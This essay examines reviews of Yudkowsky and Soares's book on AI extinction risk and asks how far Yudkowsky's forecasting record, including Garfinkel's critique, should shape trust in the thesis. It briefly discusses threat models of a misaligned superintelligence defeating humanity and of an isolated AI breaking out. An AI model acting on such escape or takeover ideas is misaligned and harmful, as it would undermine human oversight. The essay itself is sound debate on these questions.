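Evidence from today's AI does not settle whether the book's thesis is true, so readers may look at its authors' track record instead. But of six reviews, only Clara Collier's and the Guardian's hold a failed forecast against Yudkowsky. The other four are by Scott Alexander, Kelsey Piper, Jakub Kraus and the reviewer for Transformer.

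### What reviewers did with the past

Collier writes that AI has changed completely since 2008 while the authors' conclusions have stayed the same, and she calls the book "a regression". She thinks its biggest weakness is that both authors are "persistently unable to update their priors", that is, to change their beliefs in response to new evidence. She adds that Yudkowsky described this failing himself as a young blogger. She mentions his misjudgement of neural networks mainly to argue that it should have changed his mind about other things too. She disagrees with his old argument but finds it consistent, and she advises newcomers to read his old blog posts instead of the book.

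Keeping the same conclusion for twenty years is a fault only if the new evidence was relevant to it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the arrival of deep learning as largely irrelevant to the danger of superintelligence, while Collier thinks it gave them reason to reconsider.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that people have often minimised catastrophic risks, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The reviewer replies that many predicted catastrophes never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug, and brings up Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast. But the reviewer adds that someone can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Guardian later chose the book as one of the best of 2025, according to the American publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares.

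On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ridicules people who cite one failed prediction as if it proved that all predictions fail. He is more sympathetic to people's usual habit of waiting for firmer evidence before changing their lives over reports that sperm counts are collapsing or the bees are dying. He thinks this habit has spared the world some terrible mistakes. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and he thinks a truly serious global response would have been far worse. But the same habit left countries unprepared for COVID.

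The history of failed doom predictions is a reason to be cautious about any new one, but it can't show whether the new one is true. Alexander puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 25%. He also thinks it is hard to make reasonable assumptions that put the chance of the full nightmare within the next decade below 5 or 10%.

He also recalls that the authors' opponents made mistakes. In about 2005, people told Yudkowsky that nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet. Companies now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet. The authors' side had ingenious explanations of how an isolated AI might break out, which so far nobody has needed. A fair record of the debate would include both facts.

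Other reviewers mostly judge the argument. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Kelsey Piper says that one could say a lot about Yudkowsky as a person, but that when a book claims everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct. She agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and thinks companies should not be trying to build superintelligence, but she finds the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Yudkowsky's pessimism has been stable since 2022 and calls the book's thesis unproven. He suggests that Yudkowsky may have been too confident when he told a journalist they had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Transformer's reviewer, in *Book Review*, tells Yudkowsky's history as a tragedy, finds that he and Soares explain their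 core arguments decently, and objects most to their style.

Opinions of the book as a whole vary widely. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* calls it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and "low-grade tech analysis". A review quoted on the review aggregator Book Marks says the authors rely on flat assertions and shaky analogies instead of scientific evidence. The political scientist David Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, says the book deserved Adam Becker's scathing review in The Atlantic. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, reports that the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade and that the New York Times likened it to Scientology. Marcus thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

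The magazine Arc says that "traces of the old Yudkowsky remain", because he and Soares still think that people might one day build a benevolent superintelligence. It credits this observation to Émile P. Torres, who reviewed the book very critically. Yudkowsky has kept part of his early hope rather than simply switching sides, but he now thinks that people are nowhere near able to fulfil it.

### The case from Yudkowsky's record

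The fullest case against relying on Yudkowsky's judgement appeared three years before the book. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* in 2022, after Yudkowsky had written that humanity would not solve alignment and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that people, especially newcomers to the subject, were accepting this because Yudkowsky believed it. His argument has five steps:

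1. People who cannot fully assess an argument may reasonably give some weight to the opinion of someone who has studied the subject for years.
2. The right amount of weight depends partly on how good that person's earlier judgements were.
3. Yudkowsky's record on dangerous technologies is mixed at best, and he tends to state dramatic views with too much confidence.
4. His near-certainty about AI is another dramatic view of the same kind.
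5. He does not seem to have taken his earlier mistakes into account.

Garfinkel concludes that people should defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He does not conclude that Yudkowsky's arguments are wrong, and he recommends reading them. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, and said that even this was extremely high.

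He supports the third step with five examples, two of which he calls fairly clear-cut: the nanotechnology forecast and the expectation that Yudkowsky's institute would build a superhuman AI by about 2010. He also points out how highly the institute rated its own ideas. In the 2001 documentation for Flare, its programming language, the institute promised to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. In 2005 Yudkowsky seems to have thought that his latest theory might let a very small team build AGI. These were judgements about his own insights, so they are relevant to how far anyone should trust his insights now.

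Garfinkel calls the other three examples "somewhat disputable". One is Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little computing power sets off an intelligence explosion. Another is his confidence in his early arguments for AI risk. Yudkowsky recalls having thought disaster about 50% likely at the time, and Garfinkel believes the arguments had too many gaps to justify that.

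The last of the three concerns "coherence arguments". Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with, three pennies poorer. A theorem shows that an agent whose preferences avoid this and certain other faults will act as if it were maximising some score. Yudkowsky made this kind of reasoning central to a 2016 introduction to AI risk. Critics answer that it is little help in predicting what an AI will do, because almost any behaviour maximises some score. For example, a machine that only twitches maximises a score that rewards exactly those twitches.

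For the fifth step, Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky has discussed his early mistakes mainly to explain why he took so long to worry about AI. Garfinkel could not find an account of what Yudkowsky had learned about forecasting from the failed forecasts. A defender pointed to the imaginary conversation in the 2021 essay on timelines, in which Yudkowsky excuses his younger self for not using probabilities. Yudkowsky admits the mistake there but says little about what caused it.

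### Youth, selection and going first

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders thought it unfair to judge him by opinions he held at 20 and has since disowned. One compared this to judging someone by a school essay, and recalled believing in high school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. Garfinkel replied that people do not usually found an organisation because of a school essay, or spend years working on the danger it describes. He also said that old forecasts are the easiest to judge, because enough time has passed to check them.

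A forecast stays on someone's record after they disown it, but it may then be weaker evidence of how they think now. If Yudkowsky had said that he was merely unlucky about nanotechnology and would reason the same way again, the mistake would count heavily against his present views. He says instead that he no longer holds the opinions he had as a young man, so the forecast is weak evidence of how he reasons in his forties. It would be weaker still if he had explained what he now does differently.

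A second objection is that Garfinkel chose only failures, and he openly called the examples "cherry-picked". When he shared the essay on LessWrong, a reader asked why he would publish something he knew to be strongly misleading. Suppose two people each make 100 forecasts, and one gets 90 right and the other 40. A critic could list five failures by either of them, so the list would not show who was the better forecaster. It could still disprove a claim that one of them was hardly ever wrong. Garfinkel was partly answering a claim like that, since he kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record.

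The disputable examples are mistakes only if Yudkowsky's critics are right about takeoff and the strength of his arguments, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. One defender still accepted nearly all of Yudkowsky's views in those examples and thought he had, if anything, been underconfident about disaster. The defender added that nobody can expect Yudkowsky to confess to errors he does not believe he made. Anyone who uses these examples to discredit his present view must first assume that part of it is wrong. Only the two clear-cut examples, which are also the oldest, avoid this problem.

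An alignment researcher objected that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since people who never make a large claim cannot get one wrong. The researcher agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for that and still take his general outlook more seriously than almost anyone else's. As evidence, the researcher said that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that Paul Christiano, one of his main opponents, had just published a long list of points on which they agreed.

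Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and estimating probabilities are separate skills. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did, and may even have been first because of a tendency to believe things too soon. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky's influence was irrelevant. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his estimates would be just as reliable.

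### Whether the exact probability matters

The researcher who defended Yudkowsky also argued that people rarely need an exact probability, and that few funding decisions would change if Yudkowsky's estimates were twice as high as they should be. Another participant disagreed, using the example of work to stop a pandemic from wiping out humanity. That work matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in half of all futures if the chance is 50%. Others guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was nearer 95%, in which case the work would matter in one future out of 20.

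The same question arises for the policies the book proposes. According to Piper, Yudkowsky thinks of superintelligence as he would a plane with a 50% chance of crashing, which should be grounded before any more tests. Many people would also ground a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so a reader who thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic might still support a ban on building superintelligence.

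To enforce the ban, Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to be ready to attack countries that break it. The Spectator's reviewer thinks this could easily start a nuclear war. Someone might accept a 10% risk of nuclear war to avoid near-certain extinction, but refuse it if the chance of extinction were only 5%. So, more than the case for the ban itself, the case for the harshest measures depends heavily on how confident the authors are and whether they should be.

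### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel warned in the essay that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something. After the discussion, he wrote that he had not properly supported his main claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. He thought he should either have defended it in more detail or presented the essay only as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He also said he would have added caveats to the example about coherence arguments, or left it out.

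He also explained that he had used the first examples that came to mind. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. They left him with the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. He had wanted to call the examples typical, but realised he couldn't defend this without a much longer study.

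Garfinkel did not withdraw his claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and he still believed that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. Both positions are reasonable, but five selected cases can only suggest a bias. Measuring it would require collecting Yudkowsky's forecasts without knowing in advance which had failed, and nobody in the discussion had done that.

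### The request to judge arguments alone

Soares and Yudkowsky ask readers of the supplement to consider arguments apart from the people who make them. The most biased person in the world may say that it is raining, they write, "but that doesn't mean it's sunny". They point out that one can find a reason to dismiss anyone, such as that academics are out of touch, companies want publicity or nonprofits want donations. People who dismiss arguments this way end up with beliefs that depend on whom they chose to dismiss.

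This is good advice for anyone who can look out of the window, but someone in a windowless room could sensibly ask how often the person had been right about the weather before. Readers of the book are in both positions. They can check how gradient descent works or whether one claim follows from another, but they can't observe a superintelligence.

The authors' advice also concerns motives, which are different from past accuracy. A motive to mislead others or deceive oneself doesn't show that anyone has done so, while a failed forecast shows that the forecaster was wrong at least once. A reader could agree to ignore the authors' salaries and still want to know how their predictions turned out.

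Yudkowsky and Soares mostly follow their own advice when they discuss other people. They say they don't open the book by accusing company executives of having an incentive to call AI safe, and that they examine developers' plans on their merits. But they also say they spend some time on the history of scientists who were too optimistic, and in a passage Collier quotes, they compare today's optimists to alchemists who thought they could turn lead into gold. Both are arguments from a track record, though a group's rather than one person's. They are a fair reason for caution, but they are open to the Guardian reviewer's reply that people who predict catastrophes have a poor record too.

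### Appeals to experience

The book's publishers ask readers more directly to trust Yudkowsky and Soares. The American publisher describes them as "two of the field's earliest researchers", and the British publisher calls them "two pioneering researchers in the field". Such descriptions influence readers, though authors do not always write them. A review in India's World introduces Yudkowsky and Soares as researchers who have spent decades trying to prevent the disaster they describe. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the Effective Altruism Forum, the reviewer expected a clear explanation because Yudkowsky had worked on AI safety for over twenty years, but found the book disappointingly vague and abstract.

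Yudkowsky and Soares mention their experience in the book too, though more modestly. In chapter 5 they write that "over decades of experience" they have found it hard for people to accept that a superintelligence would have no use for humans. They claim long experience of explaining the argument, which Yudkowsky certainly has, but they do not say that this experience makes the argument right.

The introduction comes closer to an appeal for trust when it claims that MIRI was the first organised group to warn about superintelligence. Readers who take this as a sign of good judgement are relying on the authors' record, and should look at the rest of it too. The warning deserves credit, because few people took the subject seriously when Yudkowsky began. But it was partly a prediction about how a superintelligence would behave, and nobody can check that part yet.

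Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar appeal in the supplement, where they cite MIRI's early change of course as evidence that they can change their minds. On the same page, they ask readers to set aside who is speaking. Since they treat their past as relevant when it reflects well on them, they can't object when a critic brings up a part that doesn't.

### Trusting an author and testing an argument

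A track record can affect how much someone trusts an author without affecting the author's argument. Suppose a reader studies the argument that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, checks what she can, and decides that it has a 30% chance of being right. She then learns that Yudkowsky is nearly certain of it. How much his certainty should change her estimate depends on how often he would be that certain about a disaster that was not going to happen.

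| Chance that he would be nearly certain if the disaster is real | Chance that he would be nearly certain if it is not | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 72% |
| 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |

The failed nanotechnology forecast is a reason to move down the table, and the early warning about AI is some reason to move back up. But even in the bottom row, her estimate stays at 30%. A bad record can remove the extra weight she would have given to Yudkowsky's opinion, but it doesn't refute the argument she has already examined. She would have to believe that he is more likely to predict disaster when none is coming than when one is to go below 30%, and Garfinkel doesn't claim anything like that.

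If she could check every step of the argument, as in a geometry proof, she would not need Yudkowsky's opinion. The reviewers who say least about his record identify steps that readers cannot check or that the authors do not defend. Piper finds two assumptions that the authors rely on throughout but barely argue for. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more warning signs is pointless. She says that searching the online notes for missing steps was exasperating.

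Kraus thinks the authors leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the third, he objects, much as Collier does, that they do not explain why they expect a clean break between safe and dangerous AI. He also doubts that governments and companies would stay as passive as they do in the book's extinction story.

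A reader who accepts such a break only because the authors have studied AI for so long is trusting their judgement about how AI will develop, so she has good reason to ask how Yudkowsky's earlier judgements on that subject turned out. One was his mistaken belief that AI would pass quickly from the village idiot's level of intelligence to Einstein's. His early predictions of when nanotechnology would arrive would be less relevant, and his 2008 warning that neural networks are opaque would count in his favour on a different question.
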